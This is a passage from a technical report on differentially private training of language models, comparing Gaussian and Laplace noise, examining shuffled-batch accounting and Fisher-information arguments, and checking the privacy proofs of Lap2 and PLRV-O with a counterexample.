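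Sampling also shrinks the signal. At q = 1%, a batch contains a hundredth of the data, so the sum of its gradients is about a hundred times smaller. To reach μ = 1 over 10,000 steps, Gaussian noise needs σ = 100 if every step uses all the data, and σ = 1.20 if q = 1%. Relative to the signal, the noise is 20% larger with sampling. Sampling reduces computation, because each step processes only a hundredth of the examples. *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves that, as the number of steps grows, the required σ becomes proportional to q, so the noise relative to the signal no longer depends on the batch size.

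For Laplace noise, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 141 with all the data. At q = 1%, it gives 1.70 for a spread-out gradient, which is again 20% more relative to the signal, and 1.31 on one coordinate, which is 7% less. Under Laplace noise, a method like DP-ZO can therefore gain a little privacy from small batches, while DP-SGD loses some.

### Combining coordinates before sampling

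All coordinates of a step's gradient come from the same random batch. Anna's text shifts either all of them or none, so an analysis must combine the coordinates before accounting for sampling.

The reverse order describes a different and more private procedure. Suppose her gradient has 100 non-zero coordinates and q = 1%. If every coordinate had its own draw, a typical step would shift about one coordinate, and the noise would easily hide it. In real training, an average of 99 steps out of 100 shift nothing and the other shifts all 100 coordinates together, so an attacker can combine the evidence from all 100.

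Sampling each coordinate separately and then adding the results replaces the product in the formula for χ² with a sum, and the error is small only when there is plenty of noise. For Laplace noise and a spread-out gradient, the sum is 1/b², which gives 2 instead of 6.39 at s = 1 and 8 instead of 2,980 at s = 0.5.

Gaussian noise provides a test of the rule. Rotating the axes cannot change its privacy, so χ² at σ = 0.5 must be 53.6 however many coordinates the gradient covers. The reverse order gives 53.6 for a gradient on one coordinate and 4 for a spread-out gradient of the same length, so it must be wrong. Mironov and colleagues combine the coordinates first, while Mohammady and colleagues reverse the order in the theorem behind Lap2. (Different steps do have separate batch draws, so an accountant correctly applies sampling to each step before adding up the steps.)

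### Shuffled data with an accountant for independent sampling

All of this assumes that each example enters each batch independently. Most training software instead shuffles the data and splits it into equal batches. Independent sampling requires random access to the data, which is slow when the dataset does not fit in memory. It also produces batches of varying size, which some software handles by recompiling the program. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), leading implementations often shuffle but report the privacy guarantee for independent sampling.

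*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows that shuffling records into batches, but calculating ε as if each batch were sampled independently, can understate ε severely. In its example, Anna's record contributes +1 to its batch and every other record contributes −1. The neighbouring dataset replaces her record with a blank that contributes 0. With B records per batch, every batch that doesn't include her place in the shuffled order sums to −B. The batch that does include it sums to −B + 2 if her record is real and −B + 1 if it is blank. If there is little noise, this batch stands out in both cases, so the attacker can tell which batch to examine. With independent sampling, the other records in a batch give the attacker no information about whether Anna's is there.

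For one pass of 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, they found that ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling but above 10.994 with shuffling. Processing the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so the shuffle adds almost no protection. At a multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with independent sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling. The example is a worst case, since other people's texts rarely all pull in the direction opposite to Anna's, but a differential privacy guarantee has to cover worst cases. For large enough ε, shuffling has a smaller δ than independent sampling, because even a fixed order does and shuffling never gives less privacy than a fixed order.

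Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the analysis to several passes and made independent sampling practical for large datasets. They set a maximum batch size somewhat above the average, filled smaller batches with dummy examples of zero weight, and randomly dropped examples from the few batches that were too large. A small correction to the analysis accounts for the dropped examples. Models trained with shuffling and with independent sampling performed similarly at the same noise level, but shuffling did worse at the same small ε, even though the comparison used an optimistic estimate of shuffling's privacy.

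Ertan and van Dijk (2026) show in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that if the noise multiplier is below 1/√(2 ln M) for one shuffled pass of M steps, some attacker can distinguish the two datasets with substantial success. At M = 10,000, the threshold is 0.23, and below it the attacker can keep both error rates at or under about 27%. Privacy can still be poor above the threshold. Chua and colleagues found an ε of about 11 at a multiplier of 0.5. Ertan and van Dijk prove the same limitation for independent sampling, up to constant factors.

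Some newer schemes assign each example to one randomly chosen batch, or to a fixed number of them. These schemes are about as easy to run as shuffling, and their guarantees are closer to those of independent sampling. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still use shuffled batches for efficiency.

The numerical comparisons by Chua and colleagues and the threshold by Ertan and van Dijk are for Gaussian noise, and the problem depends partly on the noise. It disappears with Laplace noise and a pure guarantee, because shuffling is at least as private as a fixed order, and a pure accountant that assumes independent sampling gives an ε at least as large as that of a fixed order.

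With a positive δ, Laplace noise on a single number should also hide which batch contains Anna's record better than Gaussian noise with the same small standard deviation. In the example by Chua and colleagues, including her record in a batch makes any output at most e^(2/b) times as likely. At a standard deviation of 0.5 this factor is 286, which is too small to single out one batch among 10,000 because about 17 of the other batches reach it by chance. This protection is lost when a gradient is spread over many coordinates, because Laplace noise then acts like Gaussian noise with a smaller standard deviation. For DP-SGD on a large model, replacing Gaussian noise with Laplace noise of the same standard deviation would therefore increase the error from shuffling.

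## The argument that Gaussian noise is best for large models

When a gradient is spread over very many coordinates, Laplace noise hides it only as well as Gaussian noise with 0.71 times the standard deviation. This is one case of a more general argument, which concludes that no independent noise of the same variance protects such gradients better than the Gaussian. It has three premises:

1. Training responds to the noise mainly through its variance.
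2. With ℓ2 clipping, the privacy loss from a spread-out gradient is nearly normal even within a single step, and it depends on the noise only through its Fisher information, a measure of how visible a small shift of the noise is.
3. For a given variance, Gaussian noise has the least Fisher information.

Each premise has exceptions, and in some of them another noise can match or beat the Gaussian.

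### Why the variance matters most to training

Suppose a training step subtracts η times the noisy average gradient, where η is the learning rate and the noise has mean zero and variance v on every coordinate. If the loss is a quadratic function of the parameters, the noise raises the expected loss after the step by exactly

(η²/2) · v · (h₁ + … + h_d),

where hᵢ is the curvature of the loss along parameter i. Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal variance therefore do the same damage on average. A real loss is not quadratic, so the shape of the noise has some effect. For symmetric independent noise, it first appears in the fourth derivative along each single parameter, where the term for Laplace noise is twice the Gaussian one. These terms contain η⁴ instead of η², so they are tiny when the learning rate is small.

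Over thousands of steps, the noise also moves each parameter by the sum of many small draws, and such a sum is close to normal whatever the distribution of the individual draws. Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, approximate DP-SGD by a continuous random process that keeps only the covariance of the noise. When no gradient needs clipping, their bound on the loss levels off at a floor proportional to the learning rate, the number of parameters and the sum of two variances, one from the random choice of batch and the other from the privacy noise. The formula uses no other property of the noise, but their privacy noise is always Gaussian, so their experiments don't test other shapes.

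### Noise with infinite variance

Training can work even when the noise has infinite variance, so variance is not all that matters. *Differential Privacy of Noisy (S)GD under Heavy-Tailed Perturbations* (Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2024) studies such noise using α-stable distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian at α = 2 and has infinite variance for every smaller α. Heavy tails have some appeal for privacy because, far from the centre, the density falls so slowly that a small shift barely changes it. An extreme output therefore reveals almost nothing, whereas with Gaussian noise the extreme outputs reveal the most.

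For α between 1 and 2, they proved that noisy gradient descent satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy with δ of order log(n)/n for n training examples. The bound does not grow with the number of steps. The proof does not require clipping, but it assumes that the data are bounded, that the gradients change in a controlled way with the data and the parameters, and that the loss rises steeply enough far from the origin.

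In the paper's linear regression test, with 10 parameters and 30,000 examples, the noise scale needed for δ = 0.1 rose from 0.02 at α = 2 to 0.05 at α = 1.6. The test error rose gradually as the tails grew heavier, but above α = 1.8 it was about the same as with Gaussian noise. In a logistic regression with 100,000 examples and δ = 0.25, heavier tails did no clear harm.

These guarantees are much weaker than those in the rest of the field. A δ of 0.1 would allow a procedure that publishes about 3,000 of the 30,000 records in full. Even the theoretical δ of order log(n)/n is above the usual limit of 1/n.

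Ten parameters are also too few to show what happens in a language model. The α-stable noise in these tests is a Gaussian vector multiplied by one random factor that all the coordinates share. With 125 million coordinates, an attacker can estimate that factor almost exactly from the length of the noisy sum, so each step amounts to a Gaussian release with a known σ. A constant σ avoids steps where the factor is so small that it gives little privacy or so huge that the noise ruins the model.

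The theory of private training with heavy-tailed noise is also less developed. *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities* (2025) explains why earlier proofs for noisy gradient descent do not carry over to this noise. Those proofs use the Gaussian form of the noise directly and depend on the log-Sobolev inequality, which may fail when the tails are heavy.

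### How the losses of many coordinates add up

The second premise concerns the attacker. Let gᵢ be one entry of Anna's clipped gradient, and let p be the density of the noise on that coordinate. If gᵢ is small compared with the noise, the privacy loss at that coordinate has a mean of about gᵢ²·I/2 and a variance of about gᵢ²·I, where

I = E[(p′(z)/p(z))²]

is the Fisher information. With independent noise, the losses at different coordinates add up. Their total has mean ‖g‖₂²·I/2 and variance ‖g‖₂²·I, and if no coordinate dominates, the central limit theorem makes it nearly normal. Gaussian noise with σ = 1/√I has exactly this distribution of losses. The clinic needed thousands of releases of its count before the total loss looked normal, but a gradient with millions of coordinates gets there in one step.

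For Laplace noise, p′/p is always 1/b or −1/b, so I = 1/b². Suppose Anna's gradient has 10,000 entries of 0.01, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, and the Laplace noise has b = 3.73. Each coordinate contributes a privacy loss between −0.0027 and 0.0027, and the total has a mean of 0.036 and a standard deviation of 0.27. Gaussian noise with σ = 3.73 would give the same mean and standard deviation, and it gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With Laplace noise the total can never exceed 26.8, but as with the clinic's repeated counts, that limit is far too high to matter. The Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 5.3, compared with 3.73 for the Gaussian noise.

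Dong, Su and Zhang (2021), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*, proved a version of this result that also covers noise whose coordinates depend on one another. They consider a release of n numbers with ℓ2 sensitivity 1. The noise vector X has a density proportional to exp(−φ(x)), where φ is convex and takes the same value at x and −x. X must have finite variance and finite Fisher information, which is now an n × n matrix.

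The designer multiplies X by √λ/μ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of that matrix. As n grows, the privacy of the release approaches Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ for nearly all directions in which one person's data could shift the answer. The theorem requires three conditions:

- For nearly all directions of a shift v, φ(X + v) − φ(X) is close to a constant plus v·∇φ(X), where ∇φ is the gradient of φ.
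- The vector ∇φ(X) has almost the same length in every draw.
- The Fisher information matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, so a shift is about equally visible in every direction.

Densities proportional to exp(−‖x‖ₚ^α) satisfy all three conditions when p and α are both at least 1. These include independent Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and noise shaped to the ℓ2 norm. In the paper's computations, the exact privacy curves were close to the Gaussian limit with only 30 coordinates.

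Requiring φ to be convex excludes noise that can give less privacy at a larger scale. Suppose the noise is always an even integer, and two datasets differ in one person's data, which changes a count by 2. Both datasets can then produce the same outputs. Doubling the noise makes it always a multiple of 4, so any single output reveals which dataset it came from.

A designer adding noise to a single number can choose among noises with very different privacy curves, such as the Laplace distribution with its tails cut off. For a large model, this choice makes little difference among the noises covered by the theorem, because in high dimensions they all have nearly the same curve, up to their scale.

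The Laplace distribution with cut-off tails has infinite Fisher information because its density drops abruptly to zero, so it is not among these distributions. In many dimensions it does worse than ordinary Laplace noise. With b = 1 and cuts at ±11.4, the probability that a single published number proves Anna's presence was 10⁻⁵. For a gradient of ℓ2 norm 1 spread evenly over 125 million coordinates, the probability that at least one coordinate proves it is about 6%. Moving the cuts outward removes this risk but makes the noise almost the same as ordinary Laplace noise.

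### Gradients concentrated on a few coordinates

The theorem does not cover a small fraction of directions. For example, if Anna's data change only the first of the n numbers, her privacy depends only on the noise added to that number, however large n is. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025) traces the exception to Sudakov's theorem, which the proof uses. Under that theorem, most, but not all, one-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional random vector are close to normal. Dong, Su and Zhang warn that their result is therefore not a valid privacy guarantee, which must cover every pair of neighbouring datasets. Real gradients also do not point in uniformly random directions, so exceptions that are rare among all directions may not be rare for real texts.

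Concentrated gradients seem likely in a language model's embedding table, which stores one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. When the model reads a text, it uses only the rows for the tokens in that text, so the gradient can be zero in almost all the other rows. But each row in RoBERTa-base has 768 numbers, so even a gradient confined to a single row can still be spread over many more coordinates than the 30 in those computations. A serious exception to the argument for Gaussian noise would require a few entries of the gradient to outweigh all the rest.

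With Laplace noise, unlike Gaussian noise, the privacy loss depends on how the gradient is spread across coordinates. If b = 3.73 and the whole gradient lies on one coordinate, the privacy loss never exceeds 0.27, while a spread-out gradient of the same length requires ε = 1. At ε = 0 the concentrated gradient is worse, with a δ of 0.125 compared with 0.107 for the spread-out one, so no single gradient is the worst case at every ε.

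Even if Anna's gradient is concentrated, Laplace-based training at ε = 1 needs just as much noise, because ℓ2 clipping also allows spread-out gradients and the guarantee has to cover them. To benefit from concentration, the designer would need a clipping rule that limits spread-out gradients more tightly. ℓ1 clipping does this, but it shrinks them by a factor of thousands in a model with 125 million parameters.

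The argument for the Gaussian therefore holds as long as spread-out gradients are possible, even if they aren't the worst case for Laplace noise, because they already force b to be about as large as σ. A developer who wants to use Laplace noise with ℓ2 clipping has to prove something harder, that no other gradient requires an even larger b.

### The least visible noise for a given variance

The third premise is a case of the Cramér–Rao inequality, a classical result in statistics. For noise with mean zero and a smooth density p, let s(z) = −p′(z)/p(z). Integration by parts shows that the average of z·s(z) is exactly 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this average is at most the average of z² times the average of s(z)². The first of these averages is the variance and the second is the Fisher information, so

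variance × Fisher information ≥ 1.

The two sides are equal only if s(z) is proportional to z. The logarithm of the density is then quadratic, which makes the noise Gaussian.

The table applies this to noises with density proportional to exp(−|x|^β), up to scale. The last column gives the standard deviation each noise needs to protect a spread-out gradient as well as Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 does.

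| β | Variance × Fisher information | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace) | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.17 |

Noise distributions close to the Gaussian need very little extra noise for the same privacy, while Laplace noise needs √2 times the Gaussian's standard deviation. For RoBERTa-base at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with ℓ2 clipping at 1, the noise vector in a single step has a length of about 41,700 with Gaussian noise and about 59,000 with Laplace noise. Sampling batches at random does not change the ratio, because it transforms the privacy loss of the whole step in the same way for both kinds of noise.

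Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues show that, with the best learning rate, the remaining gradient of the loss is at most of order 1/(ε·n). Multiplying the noise by √2 has the same effect on this bound as removing 29% of the training examples.

Staircase and uniform noise do much worse than Laplace noise. Their densities have jumps that move when the noise is shifted slightly, so their Fisher information is infinite. As a gradient of fixed ℓ2 norm spreads over more coordinates, more of its entries move the output across a jump, and the privacy loss keeps growing. Staircase noise may suit a single number well, but it is therefore a poor choice for a gradient with ℓ2 clipping.

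### Noise that depends on all coordinates at once

The Cramér–Rao inequality also holds for noise vectors whose coordinates are not independent. Dong, Su and Zhang proved that, for the noises their theorem covers, μ² times the expected squared length of the noise is at least n, the number of coordinates, and that Gaussian noise achieves exactly n. Independent Laplace noise gives 2n. Noise with density proportional to exp(−‖x‖₂) gives n + 1, which is practically the same as the Gaussian value when n is 125 million.

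This answers a suggestion by Rinberg and colleagues that drawing the whole noise vector jointly, instead of one coordinate at a time, might improve results for noises with β below 2. The Gaussian would not benefit, because it is the only spherically symmetric noise whose coordinates are independent. For Laplace-like noise, drawing the vector jointly halves the squared error, but with many coordinates that only reduces the error to the Gaussian's.

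### Small shifts and Schrödinger's equation

In *Schrödinger Mechanisms*, Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues reached the same criterion from a different problem, in which a curator releases single numbers many times. They prove that, for a fixed δ, the total ε divided by the number of releases approaches the average privacy loss of one release under the worst allowed shift as the number of releases grows. For a small shift a, that average is approximately a²·I/2, where I is the noise's Fisher information. The best noise for small sensitivity is therefore the one with the least Fisher information among all noises whose expected distortion stays within a limit.

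The cost function c(z) expresses how harmful an error of size z is. The optimal density is the square of a positive function y that solves

y″(z) = (θ·c(z) − E)·y(z),

where θ and E are constants. In quantum mechanics, the same equation describes a particle in its lowest energy state, which gives the noises their name. If the cost is the squared error, the solution is the Gaussian.

Their limit is somewhat unrealistic. At a fixed sensitivity, ε grows in proportion to the number of releases, so the guarantee eventually becomes worthless. The criterion still applies to an ordinary run with a moderate total ε, because the mean and variance of the total privacy loss both increase with I.

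The result also depends on the shift being small. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) explains that Gaussian noise is strictly suboptimal at any fixed sensitivity, even for many releases, and becomes optimal only as the sensitivity goes to zero. *Optimizing Noise Distributions for Differential Privacy* (Gilani, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) measured the possible gain for ten releases of a number with sensitivity 1. With a standard deviation of 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the optimised noise had ε = 1.62, compared with 1.74 for Gaussian noise and 1.76 for Laplace noise.

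That gain of about 7% could be worthwhile for a statistical office that publishes a few figures, but it offers little for a gradient spread across many entries. If a gradient has ℓ2 norm 1 and 125 million equal entries, each entry is about 0.00009, which is tiny compared with any noise in ordinary use.

### Other measures of error

Gaussian noise is optimal when error is measured by its square. Alghamdi and colleagues show that if error is measured by its absolute value instead, the optimal density is the square of an Airy function. They compared this noise with Laplace noise of the same average absolute error, at a sampling rate of 1% and δ = 10⁻⁸. The Airy noise had the smaller ε at every number of releases up to 2,000, and its advantage grew with more releases.

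Gaussian noise is very close to this optimum. For the same Fisher information, its average absolute error is 0.8% larger than that of Airy noise, while that of Laplace noise is 26% larger. Measuring absolute instead of squared error therefore gives no practical reason to abandon Gaussian noise. Laplace noise is still worse, but by less than under squared error.

The comparison changes more if only the largest error in the vector matters. The largest of 125 million Gaussian draws is typically about 6σ, and the largest of as many Laplace draws is about 19b. *A Bounded-Noise Mechanism for Differential Privacy* proves that a specially designed bounded noise can do better than either. For k queries, it keeps every error below a constant times the sensitivity of one query times √(k·log(1/δ))/ε. With Gaussian noise, the typical largest error has an extra factor that grows slowly with k.

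Such a limit is useful for a published table in which somebody may rely on any single entry, but nobody uses one coordinate of a gradient step alone. The damage from the noise is a sum over all coordinates, weighted by curvature, so a few large draws among millions barely affect it.

PATE trains many models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on labels for public examples, so noise matters only if it changes the winner of a vote. Rinberg and colleagues added noise with β between 1 and 4 to the votes of 250 models on two sets of digit images. At equal privacy, label accuracy was about the same for all β from 1 to 2.5 and slightly lower above that, so Laplace noise (β = 1) had no clear disadvantage. One person's record affects only one model, and so at most two vote counts, whereas its effect on a gradient can be spread over many coordinates.

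### Optimisers that use only the sign

The strongest exception to the first premise comes from the optimiser. DP-SignSGD replaces each coordinate of the noisy gradient with its sign, so every parameter moves by the same amount, either up or down. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues study it because it is easier to analyse than DP-Adam, a private version of Adam, the optimiser most commonly used for language models.

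When only the sign of a noisy sum is used, the signal that remains depends on the height of the noise density at zero, p(0), rather than on the variance of the noise. If the true sum on a coordinate is G, and G is small compared with the noise, the average sign of the noisy sum is about 2·p(0)·G. This is G/b for Laplace noise with scale b and 0.80·G/σ for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. At b = σ, where both protect a spread-out gradient equally well, Laplace noise preserves 25% more of the signal.

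This reverses the usual ranking, but it does not make Laplace noise better than Gaussian noise in ordinary DP-SGD, which uses the noisy value itself. A sign has a standard deviation of about 1, so its signal-to-noise ratio under Laplace noise is G/b, which equals the ratio of G/σ for ordinary DP-SGD with Gaussian noise. The √2 penalty therefore comes from using Laplace-noised gradients as they are. Taking the sign removes the penalty and does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it needs no further access to the data. The calculation assumes that the privacy noise is much larger than the variation between random batches, which would otherwise blur the sharp peak of the Laplace density.

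Adam itself behaves more like DP-SGD in this respect. It keeps a running average of the gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. When privacy noise dominates, that square root is close to the standard deviation of the noise and changes little from step to step. Adam then acts like gradient descent with momentum and a rescaled learning rate, so the √2 penalty applies again.

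Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues found that sign-based and ordinary updates respond differently to the amount of Gaussian noise. If the learning rate and other settings stay fixed while ε shrinks, the loss floor grows as 1/ε² for DP-SGD but only as 1/ε for DP-SignSGD. If the developer retunes the learning rate for each ε, the two perform about equally well. The best learning rate is proportional to ε for DP-SGD and nearly independent of it for DP-SignSGD. Logistic regressions on film reviews and Stack Overflow posts followed this pattern, and DP-Adam behaved like DP-SignSGD. An adaptive optimiser therefore reduces the need for tuning, which itself uses up privacy, but these results give no reason to replace Gaussian noise with another kind.

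### Tests of noises between Laplace and Gaussian

Rinberg and colleagues also trained models with noise whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|^β/σ), for β from 1 to 2. They used two sets of images (CIFAR-10 and street-view house numbers), a table of census records and IMDB film reviews. For the reviews, they trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, with about a million parameters. They tuned the other settings separately for each β, ran each setting three times, and reported the best test accuracy at δ = 10⁻⁶.

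Gaussian noise (β = 2) did at least as well as every other value of β. On CIFAR-10, it reached 63.7%, 67.7% and 69.4% accuracy at ε = 1, 2 and 3. The paper also lists standard DP-SGD, with the same accountant, at 63.5%, 67.6% and 69.2%. The two methods are identical at β = 2, so these small gaps show how much results vary between hyperparameter searches.

The result agrees with the argument for Gaussian noise but doesn't test it cleanly, because the clipping rule changed along with the noise. For each β, the researchers clipped the ℓβ norm, which is the β-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power β. They chose this norm because the privacy calculation then gives the same answer for a million coordinates as for one, which makes it feasible to compute.

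The change in clipping can have a much larger effect than the change in noise. For a gradient with a million equal entries, the ℓ1.5 norm is 10 times the ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ1 norm is 1,000 times as large. Clipping at the same threshold could therefore leave a gradient 10 times shorter at β = 1.5, where the shape of the noise alone would cost only 5%. (The published pseudocode also multiplies the noise parameter σ by C for every β. With this density, the correct factor is C^β, so the two agree only if β or C is 1. If the experiments followed the pseudocode literally, some runs did not have the stated ε.)

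Given those ratios, it is surprising that Rinberg and colleagues describe the effect of β on accuracy as weak. Laplace noise with ℓ1 clipping badly damaged even Mohammady and colleagues' small image network. Rinberg and colleagues may have found a weak effect because their networks' gradients were concentrated on relatively few coordinates.

A clean test would keep ℓ2 clipping and change only the noise. In theory, Laplace noise would then need a standard deviation 41% larger than Gaussian noise, and noise with β = 1.5 would need one about 5% larger. The closest existing comparison is DP-ZO, which adds either Gaussian or Laplace noise to the same clipped number. Its calibrated noise levels at ε = 1 match the theoretical prediction for Laplace noise.

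## Noises designed to replace the Gaussian, and a check of their proofs

Several research groups have designed noise to replace the Gaussian, and some report much higher accuracy for language models at the same ε. These reports are surprising because, in theory, no independent noise of equal variance hides a spread-out gradient better than the Gaussian. Some of the designs are for single numbers, where the theory allows noise that is better than the Gaussian. At least two of the designs for language models rely on a privacy proof that contains an error.

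### Noise optimised for a single number

A computer can search for good noise directly. It divides the number line into narrow bins, treats the probability of each bin as an unknown, and minimises a measure of privacy loss while keeping the variance below a limit. The cactus mechanism, which Alghamdi and colleagues published in 2022, minimises the average privacy loss, which is what matters after very many releases. Gilani and colleagues instead minimise a Rényi divergence and choose its order to suit the number of releases. Their noise is the one that lowered ε by about 7% over ten releases.

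Liu and colleagues start from a formula. For sensitivity 1, the density of their noise is proportional to the sum, over whole numbers k from −K to K, of

e^(−|k|ε) · exp(−(x − k)²/(2σ²)).

The noise density is a row of Gaussian peaks of equal width, one at each whole number. Moving outwards from the centre, each peak is e^−ε times as high as the one before. A shift of one unit moves every peak onto its neighbour, so the density changes by a factor of at most about e^ε. Selvi and colleagues had earlier found by numerical search that optimal noise has roughly this shape.

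Calibration takes more work than for a single Gaussian, where the largest possible shift is always the worst. With several peaks, a shift of half a unit can reveal more than a shift of one, because it moves a peak into a valley. The algorithm therefore checks a fine grid of shifts between 0 and 1 and uses bisection to find the smallest σ that passes every check.

For one number at δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise designed by Liu and colleagues has an average absolute error 36% lower than that of the exactly calibrated Gaussian at ε = 0.5, 68% lower at ε = 1 and 98% lower at ε = 10. They also compared it with the best of several other non-Gaussian designs. Their noise has 4% less error at ε = 1 and 93% less at ε = 10, but at ε = 0.5 the best alternative has 44% less error than theirs.

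These figures are for a single release. For repeated releases, Liu and colleagues prove the same concentrated-privacy bound as for a Gaussian, ρ = 1/(2σ²), but σ is the width of one peak of the mixture. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that width is about 1/3, while the single Gaussian has σ = 3.73. The average privacy loss per release is roughly 0.45 for the mixture and 0.036 for the Gaussian, so a long series of releases uses up the privacy budget much faster with the mixture.

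The mixture also loses its advantage when the gradient is spread over many entries, because each entry is then tiny and the mixture's narrow peaks make tiny shifts easy to detect. By a rough calculation, the mixture's variance times its Fisher information is between 3.5 and 5 at this setting, compared with 2 for Laplace noise and 1 for the Gaussian. Liu and colleagues limit their method to one-dimensional queries, so this does not contradict their claims.

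### Laplace noise with a random scale

In *LMO-DP*, Yang, Mohammady and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first non-Gaussian mechanism for privately fine-tuning language models. It adds Laplace noise whose scale b is drawn at random from a combination of gamma, exponential and uniform distributions. Before training, a search looks for the combination that gives the most useful noise within the privacy budget, which a Rényi accountant tracks. At ε = 0.3 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, they report 92.20% accuracy for RoBERTa-large on the film reviews of SST-2, compared with about 50% for Gaussian noise, which is no better than guessing.

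A 2025 successor from largely the same group, *PLRV-O*, draws 1/b from a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ. The mean of 1/b is then kθ, and its standard deviation is that mean divided by √k. A solver picks k, θ and the clipping threshold C together to maximise C·(k − 1)·θ, which is C divided by the average absolute size of the noise, subject to the target ε. The paper reports the same 92.20% for RoBERTa-large on SST-2, now at ε of about 0.2, compared with 50.25% for Gaussian noise. For text generation, it reports that GPT2-large, trained to turn tables of facts into sentences, scored 60.7 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference texts) at ε = 0.2, compared with 39.3 for Gaussian noise.

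Yang and colleagues attribute such gains to how the moments of the privacy loss grow. For one coordinate, they grow more slowly with Laplace noise than with Gaussian noise, so a Rényi accountant can use much higher orders. This difference disappears for a gradient spread over many coordinates, because the total Laplace loss is then nearly normal. A numerical accountant doesn't use moments, so the limit on orders for Gaussian noise doesn't affect it.

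### Ordinary Laplace noise with ℓ2 clipping

Lap2, by Mohammady and colleagues, keeps b fixed and clips the ℓ2 norm instead of the ℓ1 norm. The table compares it with Gaussian noise for RoBERTa-base.

| Task | ε | Gaussian | Lap2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3.74 | 90.31% | 90.11% |
| SST-2 | 1.16 | 89.65% | 83.32% |
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 89.23% | 89.14% |
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 87.16% | 87.88% |
| QNLI | 3.65 | 83.26% | 83.73% |
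| QNLI | 1.14 | 82.61% | 82.52% |
| QNLI | 0.93 | 82.17% | 82.87% |
| QNLI | 0.52 | 80.41% | 60.87% |

Mohammady and colleagues write that Lap2 consistently matches or outperforms the Gaussian on both tasks. Their table has two clear exceptions, with Lap2 6 points behind on SST-2 at ε = 1.16 and almost 20 points behind on QNLI at ε = 0.52. The abstract highlights Lap2's 87.88% against the Gaussian's 87.16% on SST-2, but this gap is smaller than the standard error of each accuracy, which is about 0.8 points with 1,821 test examples. Lap2's accuracy on SST-2 also rises by almost 6 points when ε falls from 1.16 to 0.91, which suggests the result depends heavily on the particular run or its settings.

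Results on images are mixed too. Lap2 did slightly better than the Gaussian when fine-tuning a large image model on CIFAR-10, with 98.18% against 96.90% at ε = 0.5. It did worse when training a small network on handwritten digits, with 78.96% against 87.44% at ε = 0.13.

### How majorisation works

A guarantee for Laplace noise with ℓ2 clipping has to hold however the gradient is spread over the coordinates. Both *PLRV-O* and Lap2 handle this with majorisation, a classical method for comparing how concentrated two lists of numbers are.

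Sort the absolute entries of a clipped gradient from largest to smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first i of them add up to at most C·√i. Now construct a list x whose first i entries add up to exactly C·√i for every i:

xᵢ = C · (√i − √(i − 1)).

For C = 1, the list x begins 1, 0.414, 0.318, 0.268. No clipped gradient can have larger partial sums than x. The clipped gradient (0.6, 0.8) from the training-step example, sorted in decreasing order, has partial sums 0.8 and 1.4, while those of x are 1 and 1.414.

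If a measure of privacy loss is a sum over coordinates, and each term is a convex and increasing function of that coordinate's entry, then by majorisation theory the measure is at least as large for x as for any clipped gradient. Mohammady and colleagues show that the logarithms of the Laplace moments meet these conditions, so the accountant can compute the total for x once, without using any data.

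This step is correct, but it makes the bound looser than necessary. The list x has an ℓ2 norm larger than C, so it is not a possible gradient, and its norm grows slowly with the number of coordinates. The squared norm is about 3.5·C² for 26,000 parameters and 5.7·C² for 125 million. Mohammady and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes inflated for large models, and say their method is most effective for small and medium ones.

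### Where the proofs go wrong

The check below is original to this report, not a published result. It covers Theorem III.7 of *Lap2* and Theorem 4.5 of *PLRV-O*, which give the same formula, but not the separate proof in *LMO-DP*.

For each coordinate, the formula computes the moments of a step that includes Anna's text with probability q, then adds the logarithms of these moments over all coordinates. It therefore accounts for sampling separately in each coordinate, although all coordinates share one batch draw. Mohammady and colleagues justify the sum by comparing it with composition over training steps, but that comparison does not hold because every step draws a new batch.

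A counterexample with a single step, q = 1% and C/b = 5 shows how large the error can be. Anna's clipped gradient has 125 million equal positive entries, and everyone else's gradient is zero. The attacker counts how many of the noisy outputs are positive.

- If the batch does not contain Anna's text, the count is about 62.5 million, with a standard deviation of 5,590.
- If it does, each output is slightly more likely to be positive, and the expected count rises by about 27,950, or five standard deviations.

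The attacker concludes that Anna is in the data if the count is more than 3.8 standard deviations above 62.5 million. The probability of this is 0.0072% if her text is not in the dataset and 0.89% if it is. The second probability is higher because the batch has a 1% chance of containing her text, and the count then passes the threshold 88% of the time.

For ε = 2, the definition of differential privacy requires 0.0089 ≤ e² · 0.000072 + δ, so δ must be at least 0.008. The formula in the two papers gives a δ below 10⁻¹² for the same step, so it cannot be a valid upper bound.

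The formula implicitly assumes a separate batch draw for every coordinate. In that case, the expected count would rise by only about 280, which is too small to notice next to a standard deviation of 5,590. The theorem is correct if every step uses all the data.

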